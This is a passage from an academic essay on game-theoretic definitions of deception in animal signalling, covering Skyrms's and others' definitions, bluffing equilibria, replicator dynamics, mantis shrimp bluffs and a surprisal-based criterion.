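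Suppose now that she gives the sharp call every time there is no hawk. The probability of a hawk after a sharp call falls to 0.091, but fleeing is still best, with an expected payoff of 1.09 compared with 0.91. She now gives the soft call only when she fails to sound the alarm for a real hawk, so the flock should flee after that as well. On Fallis and Lewis's test, the extra deception hasn't undermined the signal, because the best response to the sharp call hasn't changed. But the birds now do the same thing whichever call they hear, so they have no reason to listen.

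Martínez uses a different test, which detects this kind of breakdown. As Fallis and Lewis describe it, a use of a signal in a given state is non-maintaining if and only if always sending that signal in that state would make the receiver stop responding differently to different signals and respond to all of them alike. They dispute how he applies the test to two of his games.

In one of them, the sender already sends signal 1 in every state except state 2. If she always sent it there too, the receiver would never get any other signal and would always do the same thing. Martínez takes this to show that sending signal 1 in state 2 is a non-maintaining use. Fallis and Lewis object that the receiver's action still depends on the signal, because he would do something different if another one arrived. I doubt the model can settle this, because a signal that nobody sends has no posterior, and so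 no best response.

Martínez offers the other game as a case of deception without any non-maintaining use. If the sender always sent signal 3 in state 1, the receiver would still respond differently to different signals. But he would stop responding to signal 3 as he did before, and Fallis and Lewis consider this enough to make the use non-maintaining. On their reading, this particular game is no objection to Godfrey-Smith.

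They have their own counterexamples, though, and these work on either reading. One is the variant of Skyrms's game in which amphibious females send signal 1 two times in nine and so make the male think they are probably terrestrial. If these females always sent signal 1, the male would still do best to go to the beach after it. He would go to land after signal 2, since only terrestrial females would then send it. So he would neither change his response to signal 1 nor start treating all signals alike.

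One could doubt that this female deceives anyone, since she gets 10 whichever of the two signals she sends. The game with only two signals is a stronger example, because an amphibious female who passes for terrestrial there gets 5 instead of 2. Even if she did so every time, the male would have no better response to signal 1 than going to land, and he would still go to the beach after signal 2. She therefore misleads him and gains by it, but could do it more often without undermining the signal.

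Fallis and Lewis also argue that a non-maintaining use needn't be deceptive. In the variant of Skyrms's game, an amphibious female who sends signal 2 informs rather than misleads the male. But if amphibious females sent signal 2 more than eight times in nine, he would become confident enough to go to the water, so the informative signal counts as non-maintaining under the formal test.

He would also choose the water without any signal, so it doesn't help to object that he hasn't stopped listening and that the test should require him to go back to what he would do without one. He goes to the beach only because he is unsure which type he has met, so greater honesty disrupts the arrangement as effectively as lying might.

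Martínez's reading avoids this last counterexample. If amphibious females always sent signal 2, signal 1 would come only from terrestrial females, and the male would respond to it by going to land. The table compares the two readings on all these cases:

| Use of the signal | Does it mislead? | Would the response to it change? | Would all signals get the same response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, hawks present half the time | Yes | Yes | No |
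| False alarm, hawks rare and escape worth 12 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amphibious female sends signal 1, in the variant or the two-signal game | Yes | No | No |
| Amphibious female sends signal 2 in the variant | No | Yes | No |

The third column gives Fallis and Lewis's test and the last gives Martínez's. The "No" at the top of the last column is odd. If the lookout always raised false alarms, sharp calls would become slightly better evidence of safety than of danger, and her few soft calls would come only when there was a hawk. The flock should then swap its responses, feeding after sharp calls and fleeing after soft ones.

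Adding a requirement that the signal mislead would solve the problem in the bottom row, but not the problem of the females who send signal 1. It would also bring back the scoring rules that Godfrey-Smith's proposal seemed to make unnecessary. Knowing how the signalling would respond to more deception is useful for working out how long a deceiver can succeed, but that response depends on how much the receiver would lose by ignoring the signal, as well as on whether the sender misleads him.

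### Departing from the common use

The examples so far have mostly involved a single sender, or a population that we can treat as one. McWhirter considers receivers who meet many senders and know only how the average sender behaves. A receiver then responds as well as he can to the average strategy, and an individual whose strategy is different may be able to exploit him. As Fallis and Lewis state the definition, a sender misuses a signal in a given state if two conditions hold:

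P(true state | signal from this sender) > P(true state | signal from the population)

P(some false state | signal from the population) > P(that false state | signal from this sender)

The second condition follows from the first, because the probabilities of the states add up to one. Misuse therefore means that a receiver who goes by the average use gives the true state a lower probability than a receiver who knows this sender's habits would. McWhirter counts misuse as deception only if the sender benefits and the receiver loses.

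Suppose a flock has 100 lookouts who take turns, and hawks are present half the time. Ninety-nine give the sharp call when there is a hawk and at no other time. The other, a rogue, gives it on every turn and eats what the flock leaves behind. The birds can't tell which lookout is calling.

| | Hawk | No hawk |
|---|---|---|
| After a sharp call from the average lookout | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| After a sharp call from the rogue | 0.50 | 0.50 |

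When the rogue calls and there is no hawk, both conditions hold. The probability of the true state is 0.50 given a call from her, but only 0.01 given a call from the average lookout. She gains and the flock loses, so she deceives the flock. When she calls and there is a hawk, she doesn't misuse the signal, because the true state is less probable given her call than given the average lookout's.

On McWhirter's account, the rogue's call misleads the flock because the birds interpret it by the way other lookouts use it. If we calculated the posterior from the rogue's own strategy, her call would leave the probability of a hawk at 0.5, because she gives it in every state, so it would carry no information and couldn't mislead anyone. Fallis and Lewis give the human examples of a rogue who says "I am innocent" or "I love you" when most people say these things only if they are true.

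The accuracy test can give the same answer if we calculate the posterior from the population's average strategy, since the probability of the true state then falls from 0.5 to 0.01. But this requires specifying whose strategy determines the posterior. McWhirter's definition does so, which makes it well suited to identifying deception by a minority.

That kind of deception occurs within species as well as between them. According to the University of Rochester, the biologist Adams watched hundreds of confrontations between stomatopods, crustaceans about two inches long, and showed that weaker animals can bluff stronger ones. Most biologists had thought that bluffing within a species should be rare or impossible. In *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, McWhirter applies the definition to stomatopods and to chicks that beg for food.

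### When a truthful sender counts as a deceiver

Fallis and Lewis describe a rogue who misuses a signal without misleading anyone. When the population sends signal 1, the receiver's probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). The rogue sends signal 1 in states 1 and 2 but never in state 3, so the probabilities of a receiver who knew her strategy would move to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If she sends it in state 1, she misuses it, because the true state has a probability of 1/2 given her strategy and 2/5 given the population's average strategy. Yet the receiver's probabilities become more accurate. She departs from the common use only by being more careful than other senders. Fallis and Lewis don't say whether she benefits, but they think it would be a stretch to call this deception even if she did.

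She can benefit in the variant of Skyrms's game. Suppose that seven in nine females follow a truthful strategy, always naming their own type. The rest follow a lying strategy, on which terrestrial and amphibious females name each other's type. The male can't tell which strategy a female follows. When a truthful amphibious female sends signal 2, he gives the true state a probability of 7/9. If he knew her strategy, it would be 1, so she has misused the signal. Because other females lie, he doubts her signal and goes to the beach, so she gains and he loses compared with full information. All of McWhirter's conditions hold, although she has identified herself as clearly as the signals allow.

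If every female instead mixed her signals in the same seven-to-two proportion, nothing would change for the male. But no female would depart from the average, so there would be no misuse and, if deception requires misuse, no deception. Fallis and Lewis deny that misuse is necessary because they think an amphibious female in such a population still clearly deceives the male when she sends signal 1.

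McWhirter would reply that receivers in a uniform population have learned how senders use each message, so nobody is using one misleadingly. This is a good defence of the females who share a vague signal, but it also wrongly implies that poker players who all bluff equally often do not deceive one another.

Artiga and Paternotte object that McWhirter's definition depends only on how the population behaves at one moment. If a sudden mutation made a fraction of the population start misusing a signal, to their own benefit and at the receivers' expense, the definition would count these animals as deceivers at once. Artiga and Paternotte would call the misuse a collective error, because it didn't arise from its effect on receivers. The benefit may help it spread later, but on their view deception depends on what has already happened. The objection is persuasive for the first mutants, but it weakens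 with each generation in which the misuse spreads because it benefits the senders.

McWhirter says that the definition allows everyone to deceive at equilibrium. This is possible under the two conditions only if senders differ from one another, so that each can depart from the average. The definition doesn't apply to a practice that everyone shares. If all 100 lookouts raised false alarms three times in ten and ate what the others left, the flock would lose far more food than it does to a single rogue, but none of the lookouts would count as deceiving it under the definition.

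## Whether deception can last at equilibrium

Immanuel Kant argued that it would be self-defeating for everyone to lie whenever it was to their advantage. Sober and the philosopher Michael Ruse pointed out that universal deception involves no logical contradiction, but a logically consistent practice can still collapse as soon as people try it. Skyrms later made the stronger claim, which Fallis and Lewis quote, that universal deception could be "evolutionarily consistent in the sense of being an equilibrium".

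### Universal deception

Skyrms's example is a modified version of his game with three types of female. According to Fallis and Lewis, every signal in the modified game rules out some false states and so raises the probability of others.

A game with this feature is easy to build. Suppose there are four equally likely types of female, grouped into two pairs. For each type, there is one place where the male gets 10 and the female gets 2. For each pair, there is also a compromise place where the male gets 8 and a female of either type in the pair gets 10. Anywhere else, both get 0. Females in the first pair send signal 1, and those in the second send signal 2.

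After either signal, the male expects a payoff of 8 at the compromise place and 5 at the best alternative, so he goes to the compromise place. The female gets 10, and would get 0 if she sent the other signal. Either player would do worse by changing strategy alone, so the equilibrium is strict. Yet every signal raises the probability of a false state from 1/4 to 1/2. If the male had known the female's type, she would have got 2 instead of 10 and he would have got 10 instead of 8. All of Skyrms's conditions for deception therefore hold in every state.

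On the accuracy test, nobody deceives anyone in this game. The signals also raise the probability of the true state from 1/4 to 1/2, and they eliminate only false states, as the empty cup does in the shell game. They double the male's average payoff, from 4 without signals to 8. In *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, Fallis makes the same kind of reply to Skyrms's own example. He adds that Kant would not have counted it as deception, but grants that Skyrms has shown universal deception to be possible if deception includes keeping someone from becoming better informed.

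If deception requires making the posteriors less accurate, no other game could give Skyrms the equilibrium he wanted, in which every signal deceives in every state. Averaged over all the states and signals, the posteriors are never less accurate than the prior, on either the logarithmic or the Brier rule. If every signal in every state misled the receiver, they would be less accurate on average. The result holds for any payoffs, in or out of equilibrium, but it assumes that the receiver's beliefs are the posteriors. Receivers whose beliefs lag behind the sender's behaviour could be misled every time, though presumably not for long if their mistakes lowered their payoffs.

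Kant's argument was about lying, which is different from deception. Sobel defines a lie as a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false, whatever its effect on the listener. He shows that when the players share a language and the choice of signal does not itself affect payoffs, relabelling the messages can turn any equilibrium in which the receiver's act depends on the signal into one in which every type of sender lies. The receiver draws the same conclusions as before, because he interprets the messages by how senders use them. For example, if everyone who writes a reference exaggerates by exactly one grade, readers can subtract a grade and lose no information. Universal lying can therefore be an equilibrium without deceiving anybody, which is close to what Kant thought would happen.

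### How much conflict a signal can survive

Universal deception is a demanding standard, and most deceivers need to mislead only some of the time. Whether they can do so at equilibrium depends on how much their interests conflict with the receiver's.

Suppose first that signals are free and that whatever one player gains, the other loses. The receiver can always ignore the signals and choose the best act given the prior, so he can't do worse than that at equilibrium. The sender can always choose her signals without regard to the state, which would make his responses no better than guesses, so he can't do better than that at equilibrium either. He therefore gets exactly what he would get with no signals. A signal might still shift the probabilities slightly, but not in a way he can profit from.

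If I hide a coin in one hand and want you to guess wrong, you should ignore what I tell you. If I said "left" more often when the coin was in my left hand than when it was in my right, you would follow my advice, and I would do better to reverse it. Sobel notes that when messages don't directly affect payoffs, there is always an equilibrium in which the sender says the same thing in every state. When the sender's and receiver's interests are completely opposed, no equilibrium is more useful to the receiver than that one.

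A bet in poker is not a free signal, because it changes how much the player stands to win or lose. A large bet is therefore evidence of a strong hand even though the players' interests are completely opposed. Sobel observes that in games where the receiver sees an action by a sender with private information, equilibria typically involve deception if the players choose at random between actions.

When interests conflict only in part, the receiver can have a reason to listen and the sender a reason to mislead him. The average accuracy of the posteriors still can't fall, so any signals that mislead must be outweighed by others that inform. Deception can still occur on many particular occasions.

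### A bluffing game

Two animals contest a burrow. The resident, who is the sender, is strong with probability 1/4 and weak with probability 3/4. She can threaten or not. The intruder, who is the receiver, can't see how strong she is and has to attack or retreat. The payoffs, with the resident's first, are these:

| | Attack | Retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, with or without a threat | 0, −1 | 1, 0 |
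| Weak, threatens | −1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Weak, does not threaten | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The resident always wants the intruder to leave, but the intruder wants to leave only if the resident is strong. Their interests therefore conflict only when the resident is weak. Threatening lowers the resident's payoff only if she is weak and the intruder attacks.

Suppose that strong residents always threaten and weak ones threaten one time in three. Intruders attack half of the residents that threaten and all of those that don't. To check that this is an equilibrium, start with what a threat tells the intruder:

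P(weak | threat) = (3/4 × 1/3) / (3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1) = 1/2.

- After a threat, attacking has an expected payoff of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1), or 0, the same as retreating. The intruder can't gain by attacking more or less often.
- Without a threat, the resident must be weak, so the intruder gets 1 by attacking and 0 by retreating.
- A strong resident expects 1/2 if she threatens and 0 if she doesn't.
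- A weak resident who bluffs expects 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1), or 0. She would also get 0 if she didn't threaten, so she can't gain by bluffing more or less often.

The table shows how the signals affect the intruder's accuracy, using the logarithmic rule:

| | Share of contests | Probability of the true state | Inaccuracy before | Inaccuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, threatens | 1/4 | 1/4 → 1/2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
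| Weak, bluffs | 1/4 | 3/4 → 1/2 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Weak, does not threaten | 1/2 | 3/4 → 1 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Average | | | 0.81 | 0.50 |

When a weak resident bluffs, she lowers the probability the intruder assigns to her being weak. With only two states, this is misleading on every scoring rule. But the signals improve the intruder's accuracy by 0.31 bits on average, so this equilibrium includes a misleading signal even though its signals are informative overall.

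Whether the bluff is deceptive depends on the definition. The weak resident gets no more from bluffing than from honesty, so the bluff isn't deceptive if deception requires her to do better than she would by sending a signal that doesn't mislead. Skyrms's full-information baseline gives no clear answer, because payoffs now depend on the signal as well as the act. An intruder who knew that she was weak would attack. If she still threatened, she would get −1, so compared with that baseline she gains from his ignorance. If she knew that a threat was useless and didn't make one, she would get 0, so compared with that baseline she gains nothing.

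Fallis and Lewis would call the bluff deceptive. They discuss a mating game that Shea and colleagues offer as an example of deception, in which low-quality males sometimes send the signal of high-quality ones. As with the bluff, the signal lowers the probability of the true state from 3/4 to 1/2. Fallis and Lewis count the males as benefiting because the signal is part of an equilibrium strategy. Birch's definition also counts the bluff as deceptive. Intruders retreat from threats because this protects them from strong residents, a threat raises the probability that the resident is strong, and bluffing survives only because some intruders retreat. If they all attacked, a bluff would yield −1 instead of 0.

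On average, the senders do worse with this strategy than they would with honest signalling. If weak residents never threatened, intruders would retreat from every threat, and strong residents would get 1 instead of 1/2. Weak residents would be no worse off, since they gain nothing from bluffing now, and the average payoff across both types would rise from 1/8 to 1/4. But honest signalling would not last, because any weak resident could then get 1 by bluffing.

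Intruders get an average payoff of 1/2 at the equilibrium, the same as if they ignored the signals and attacked every resident. With honest signalling they would average 3/4. So although the signals carry information on average, bluffing has destroyed all of that information's value to the receiver.

### Equilibrium and evolutionary stability

A population won't necessarily return to an equilibrium after a disturbance. The equilibrium in the bluffing game is not strict, because a weak resident loses nothing by switching to bluffing every time, and an intruder loses nothing by switching to attacking every threat.

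The equilibrium therefore fails Maynard Smith and Price's test for an evolutionarily stable strategy. Suppose a mutant always bluffs when it is a weak resident but otherwise behaves like everyone else. It does as well as the others against the existing population, so the ordinary strategy can resist it only by doing better against mutants than mutants do against each other. But mutants attack half of all threats when they are intruders, just as everyone else does, so a resident that bluffs against a mutant again does as well as an honest one would. The economist Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that, in general, only strict equilibria are evolutionarily stable in contests where the players have different roles, such as resident and intruder.

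Mixtures can be evolutionarily stable when there is only one role. In the Hawk-Dove game, which Skyrms uses to introduce the idea, each strategy does better than the other when it is rare. If Hawks become too common, they meet each other more often and their payoff falls at once. Extra bluffers, however, meet intruders rather than each other, so their payoff doesn't fall until the intruders' behaviour changes too.

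Selten's result has a striking consequence for deception. At a strict equilibrium neither player can be choosing at random, because a player who does so gets the same payoff from each option and could switch between them at no cost. Each state therefore has a single signal. Such a signal can rule out states, but it leaves the ratios between the remaining ones unchanged, so it can never lower the probability of the true state. On the logarithmic rule, then, no misleading signal can be part of an evolutionarily stable strategy in these games. (On the Brier rule there are exceptions, because ruling out a false state can count as misleading when the priors are uneven.)

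On Skyrms's own definition the result is the opposite, since signals that only rule out false states can be deceptive. The table compares the main examples:

| | Is it strict? | Does Skyrms's misinformation clause apply? | Does any signal mislead on the logarithmic rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms's equilibrium with two signals | Yes | Yes | No |
| The game with two pairs of females | Yes | Yes, in every state | No |
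| The variant in which females sometimes name the wrong type | No | Yes | Yes |
| The bluffing game | No | Yes | Yes |

The two equilibria at the bottom are non-strict in different ways. In the variant of Skyrms's game, many signalling frequencies give equal payoffs, so misleading signals could appear and disappear by chance.

In the bluffing game, selection responds as soon as the frequencies change. Let b be the share of weak residents that bluff and a the share of threats that intruders attack. Skyrms uses a continuous version of the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to that share times the difference between its payoff and the average. If strong residents always threaten and intruders attack every resident that doesn't, this gives

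rate of change of b = 3/4 × b(1 − b)(1 − 2a)

rate of change of a = 1/4 × a(1 − a)(3b − 1).

Bluffing spreads as long as intruders attack fewer than half of all threats. Once more than a third of weak residents are bluffing, attacks become more common. When intruders attack more than half of all threats, bluffing declines, and when it has fallen below a third, attacks decline too and the cycle starts again. The population goes round the equilibrium in a closed loop and never settles at it. Over a complete cycle, the share of weak residents who bluff (b) averages exactly 1/3, and the share of threats that intruders attack (a) averages exactly 1/2.

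The bluffs mislead intruders throughout the cycle, because weak residents always threaten less often than strong ones. But bluffing is more beneficial than honesty only while a is below 1/2. If deception requires this benefit, bluffing counts as deception during only part of the cycle, though an observer watching a single contest would see no difference.

The outcome also depends on details that the evolutionary stability test does not include. If a few individuals switch strategy at random in each generation, the loops shrink and the population settles close to the equilibrium. If selection acts in separate generations without this switching, the population overshoots slightly each generation and the loops slowly widen.

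Biologists have studied the same question in the Sir Philip Sidney game, where healthy animals sometimes signal need. With the costs and benefits used earlier, and equal numbers of healthy and needy senders, the game has an equilibrium in which every needy sender signals, one healthy sender in three does so, and donors respond to two signals in three. A healthy sender's signal misleads the donor by lowering the donor's probability that the sender is healthy from 1/2 to 1/4. As in the bluffing game, the healthy sender gains no more by signalling than by staying silent.

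In *Dynamic Stability and Basins of Attraction in the Sir Philip Sidney Game* (2010), Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman proved that such mixtures of honest and deceptive signalling can be stable under the replicator dynamics although they are not evolutionarily stable. They also found that these mixtures, and states with no communication, were more important for the course of evolution than the fully honest equilibrium. In *Between Cheap and Costly Signals* (2013), they and Carl Bergstrom argued that partly honest signalling explains communication between animals with conflicting interests at least as plausibly as the traditional theory, in which high signalling costs keep everyone honest.

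These results suggest that evolutionary stability is the wrong test for whether deception can last. Martínez reports that even when interests coincide completely, just under 5% of populations in simulations with three states failed to reach full communication, although it is the only evolutionarily stable outcome.

### Bluffing in mantis shrimps

Adams studied mantis shrimps (stomatopods), which live in cavities and fight over them. A newly moulted shrimp is soft and poorly able to fight, but it may still threaten an intruder with the meral spread, a display of its striking limbs. Roy Caldwell and Rick Steger first described this bluff. According to the University of Rochester, Adams concluded that there is no theoretical reason to expect signals within a species to always be reliable.

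Bluffing seems to help stomatopods. *Stomatopod Biology* reports that newly moulted residents that didn't display were much more likely to suffer damage and lose their cavity. But a resident that bluffs instead of fleeing at once runs a much greater risk of injury or death. These facts broadly fit the bluffing game, in which a bluff can succeed, but a failed bluff leaves the sender worse off than honesty would.

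The results for newly moulted residents don't fit the prediction that bluffing and honesty have equal payoffs. One reason may be that residents choose which intruders to bluff against. They bluffed more against intruders of their own size or smaller, and commonly abandoned their cavities to much larger ones. Part of the advantage of displaying could therefore come from facing weaker intruders, so the comparison with residents that didn't display doesn't measure the effect of the bluff alone.

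Choosing opponents also changes the theory, because weak residents are no longer indifferent between bluffing and not threatening. Suppose the loss from a failed bluff varies evenly between 0 and 3 from one contest to another, and the resident knows it in advance. If intruders attack half of all threats, a weak resident gains by bluffing whenever the possible loss is below 1, which happens a third of the time. Intruders then face the same mixture of threats as before and have no reason to change. Weak residents that bluff get 0.25 on average, compared with 0 for not threatening, and those that don't bluff would lose by bluffing. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that many random strategies can be understood as the combined effect of individuals in different circumstances who each have a definite preference.

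The bluff now benefits the sender even compared with an honest signal. Whether it misleads again depends on how we divide up the states. Suppose we separate weak residents by whether bluffing is worth the risk. The prior probabilities are then 1/4 for strong, 1/4 for weak residents who gain by bluffing and 1/2 for weak residents who don't. A threat rules out the last group and raises each of the others to 1/2, so a bluff improves the intruder's accuracy. If we instead count all weak residents as one state, the bluff lowers the probability of the true state from 3/4 to 1/2. It seems better to group them this way, because an intruder gets the same payoff from attacking any weak resident.

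*Stomatopod Biology* also mentions the explanation that bluffing persists because only part of the population bluffs, and only some of the time. The game supports the first half of this explanation. If fewer than half of all residents were weak, intruders would do best to retreat from threats even if every weak resident bluffed. But intruders would then learn nothing from a threat, since every resident would make one. A threat is evidence of strength, and a bluff can mislead, only because some newly moulted animals flee or stay quiet.

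### Deception away from equilibrium

Deception can matter even when it isn't part of an equilibrium. Skyrms writes, in a passage that Fallis and Lewis quote, that "a lot of life is lived out of equilibrium", and he describes deception as one of the forces that push a population towards equilibrium. This happens in Fallis and Lewis's game with only two signals, where amphibious females gain by passing for terrestrial until so many do it that the signal no longer misleads.

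How long the deception lasts depends on how strongly selection favours it. In that game, an amphibious female gets a payoff of 5 from the misleading signal and 2 from the other. If these payoffs were her entire reproductive success, the odds of an amphibious female sending the misleading signal would multiply by 2.5 each generation. Starting from 1%, its use would reach just under 50% after five generations and 71% after six. Under the logarithmic rule, the signal stops being misleading at 50%, so the deception would end by the sixth generation. It could last far longer if most of a female's reproductive success came from other things.

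A population that never reaches equilibrium could go on deceiving indefinitely. Elliott Wagner's *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012) studies a game of complete conflict with free signals and payoffs like those of rock-paper-scissors. At equilibrium the signals carry no information. Under the replicator dynamics, however, the population changes chaotically and doesn't settle down, and the signals carry some information about the state.

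Such signals must also sometimes mislead. A signal that raises the probability of one state has to lower that of another. If a population starts with every strategy present, the replicator dynamics never completely eliminate any of them, so senders will sometimes send the signal in a state whose probability it lowers. Receivers adjust to this, but senders then change their behaviour in response, so neither side ever fully adapts to the other.

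## Single signals, standing practices and failed deceptions

In the bluffing game over a burrow, intruders attack half of the residents that threaten them, so half of the weak residents that bluff end up in a fight. Whether a bluffing resident deceives an intruder who attacks her anyway depends partly on whether deception belongs to a single signal or to the practice of sending it. Skyrms's definition doesn't settle this, because its clauses apply at different levels.

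### What the clauses apply to

Whether a signal contains misinformation depends on the signal and the state. A threat from a weak resident lowers the probability that she is weak from 3/4 to 1/2, whatever the intruder does next. The word "systematically" concerns the practice, in which one weak resident in three bluffs. But the benefit to the sender and the expense to the receiver could be what they get on one occasion or what they get on average:

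| Weak resident bluffs | Intruder retreats | Intruder attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's payoff | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Intruder's payoff | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

If the intruder knew she was weak and she threatened anyway, she would get −1 and he would get 1. We use these payoffs as the baseline. If we judge each occasion separately, a bluff is deceptive when the intruder retreats but not when he attacks, because both players then get their baseline payoffs. If we judge by average payoffs instead, every bluff is deceptive, including those that end in a fight, because she gains 1 on average from his ignorance and he loses 1/2.

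The two readings agree in Skyrms's game, where the male always goes to the beach after signal 1. They diverge when a receiver chooses at random or when receivers respond differently to the same signal.

Artiga and Paternotte note a similar division among theorists. Some require every case of deception to benefit the deceiver and harm the deceived, while others require only that it belong to a pattern in which this systematically happens. Fallis and Lewis ask whether sending a particular signal in a particular state, as part of a given pair of strategies, counts as deception, so either all bluffs by weak residents count or none do. But when they state the general view behind Skyrms's definition, they describe one sender who benefits from misleading one receiver, which sounds more like a single occasion.

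In ordinary English, an advertisement can be deceptive even if some readers see through it. It seems sensible to apply "deceptive" to the practice of sending a signal in a particular state, and to say that a sender deceives a receiver only if the signal misleads the receiver on that occasion.

### Three ways for a bluff to fail

Suppose first that the intruder watched the resident moult, so he knows she is soft, and he attacks. The posterior is still 1/2, because it depends on how often residents threaten and not on what this intruder has seen. The threat therefore contains misinformation by Skyrms's definition, even though it misled nobody. On the single-occasion reading, the benefit clause means that the threat isn't deceptive, since she can't gain from ignorance that he doesn't have, but on the average reading it is. Neither reading treats failed attempts at deception as a separate category.

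In a different contest, the threat makes the intruder less sure that the resident is weak, but he attacks anyway. On the single-occasion reading, this isn't deception either. That is harder to accept, because the signal has made his probabilities less accurate, even though it hasn't changed what he does. The traditional definition concerns what someone believes, not whether he acts on it. In their later paper on mimicry, Artiga and Paternotte likewise observe that successful deception might not change behaviour in a given situation. Sobel distinguishes deception, which depends on how the audience interprets a message, from damage, which depends on the consequences.

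Other definitions give more weight to the receiver's response. Shea and colleagues say that a low-quality male has only attempted to deceive a female who refuses him, and would presumably say the same of a resident whose bluff fails. Birch requires that sending the signal produce the behaviour that the sender exploits. Weak residents' practice of making threats does produce retreats, but the failed bluff did not, so his definition has the same ambiguity as Skyrms's.

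A biologist who saw only the attack couldn't tell these two failures apart. The intruder might have known that the resident was weak, or might have thought there was at most an even chance of it and attacked anyway. The posterior is the same in both contests, so it can't distinguish them either.

The bluff can also succeed for the resident without harming the intruder. If he leaves and finds an equally good empty burrow nearby, the threat has misled him and she has kept her home, but he is no worse off. This isn't deception on the single-occasion reading of Skyrms's definition, although it would be if the definition had no harm clause. If most intruders do lose by retreating, it is still deception on the average reading.

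Artiga and Paternotte give a real example in which nobody knows whether the receiver lost anything. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp made Nikkie hold back, it deceived him, but he may have lost nothing, since he might have gained little from another attack. Similarly, a predator that overlooks a stick insect may lose nothing if there is plenty of other prey. It would be strange if the amount of other prey determined whether the insect had deceived the predator.

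Biologists have a use for the idea of a failed attempt at deception. The harmless western hog-nosed snake behaves like a venomous snake to deter predators, and if this doesn't work, it plays dead and gives off a smell of decay. To describe this sequence, we need to say that its first attempt at deception failed and that it then tried another.

### Mistakes that mislead

An honest sender can also mislead someone by accident, as the jumpy lookout does when a pigeon startles her into giving the sharp call. She makes such mistakes regularly, on three in ten occasions when there is no hawk, which is about as often as weak residents bluff. Godfrey-Smith explains that the probabilities in Skyrms's theory reflect both the rule a sender follows and any imperfections in her perception or signalling. If "systematically" refers only to frequency, it therefore can't distinguish a policy from a persistent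 fault.

The benefit clause usually excludes such mistakes, but sometimes a mistake pays. Suppose that on one in ten occasions without a hawk, there is food that the lookout can eat if the others flee. A false alarm then gives her 2, compared with 0 when there is no such food and 1 if she gives the soft call. The table compares the jumpy lookout with an opportunist who calls whenever there is food to take and is otherwise startled less often:

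| When there is no hawk | Jumpy lookout | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| Calls if there is food to take | 30% | 100% |
| Calls if there isn't | 30% | 22% |
| Calls overall | 30% | 30% |
| Average payoff from a false alarm | 0.20 | 0.67 |

If we judge each occasion separately, the jumpy lookout counts as deceiving the flock whenever a pigeon happens to startle her near food. If we average over occasions, neither lookout benefits from false alarms, because both would do better by giving the soft call. That is the right result for the jumpy lookout but the wrong one for the opportunist, who does profit from some of her false alarms even though her mistakes outweigh those gains.

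Treating "food to take" and "no food to take" as separate states reveals the opportunist's gain, but it also makes the jumpy lookout's lucky calls look like deception, because each also has a payoff of 2. Unlike the jumpy lookout, the opportunist calls more often when she benefits from calling. This suggests that the payoff helps to explain her calls, whereas the jumpy lookout would call just as often if there were never any food. A definition based only on a signal's payoff, on one occasion or on average, does not capture this difference.

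### Deception as expected misinformation

One repair is to judge a signal by what the sender expects it to do. In Mariven's forum post *A Criteron for Deception* (2026), deception is "misinformation on expectation". The post starts from the thought that Alice deceives Bob if she expects her statement to move his view of the world further from her own. It then replaces this with a better condition, that she expects the statement to make him more surprised to learn the truth:

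expected surprisal after the statement > expected surprisal before it.

Surprisal is inaccuracy measured by the logarithmic scoring rule, so this is the accuracy test with two changes. It uses Alice's expectations instead of the actual result, and Bob's credences as she imagines them instead of the posterior.

The post explains the change with the example of a patient who describes heart symptoms to a cardiologist. Suppose the patient thinks he has a 10% chance of a heart problem, and the cardiologist would start from the same figure. He expects that after hearing the symptoms, she will assign 99% probability to whatever is actually the case. Her probabilities will then differ from his, so the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between them rises from 0 to about 0.74 bits. But her expected surprisal falls from 0.47 to about 0.01 bits. Only comparing surprisals gives the right answer, that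 an honest patient doesn't deceive his doctor.

This proposal easily excludes accidents. A lookout who mistakes a pigeon for a hawk expects her call to inform the flock, so the call isn't deceptive even if she finds food afterwards. A bluff can still be deceptive if the intruder attacks, because all that matters is what the resident expected when she made the threat.

However, the proposal counts some failed attempts as deception. A resident who can reason about what intruders believe might be 99% sure that an intruder saw her moult. If he did, her threat won't affect him. If he didn't, it will lower his probability that she is weak from 3/4 to 1/2. The surprisal she expects him to have therefore rises from 0.004 to 0.010 bits, so the proposal counts her threat as deception, although she is nearly certain that he won't believe it. The condition is better suited to defining attempted deception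 than deception.

Averaging can also hide deception. Suppose a seller writes an ambiguous advertisement, and readers initially give the truth a probability of 1/2. The seller expects nine in ten readers to understand it and raise that probability to 0.9. The seller expects the rest to misread it and lower the probability to 0.1. The expected surprisal of a randomly chosen reader falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the advertisement isn't deceptive on this test, even if the seller chose the wording to get money from the readers who misunderstand it.

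The condition also does not require the sender to want to mislead anyone or to gain by it. A scientist might publish a striking result that she thinks is probably a fluke, say so plainly, and still expect most readers to believe the result. Her paper meets the condition, although she has done her best to prevent the error. Mariven regards the line between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it as blurred, and wants a test that avoids it. But the line is clear in this example, and most people would think it matters.

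The biggest drawback of Mariven's condition is that it again requires senders to have beliefs. It applies to anything that models the world, models how others model it, and chooses what to show them on that basis. This is less than a full human intention, but fireflies presumably don't do it, and bacteria certainly don't. The condition may improve on Skyrms's definition for people, but it can't replace that definition, which Skyrms meant to cover these simpler organisms as well.

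### Functions that can fail

Artiga and Paternotte's functional account, in its original version, has two conditions. A state, which may be a signal, a behaviour or a bodily feature, is deceptive if and only if:

1. It has the function of causing a misinformative state, or of preventing someone from acquiring a piece of information.
2. It actually leads to a misinformative state.

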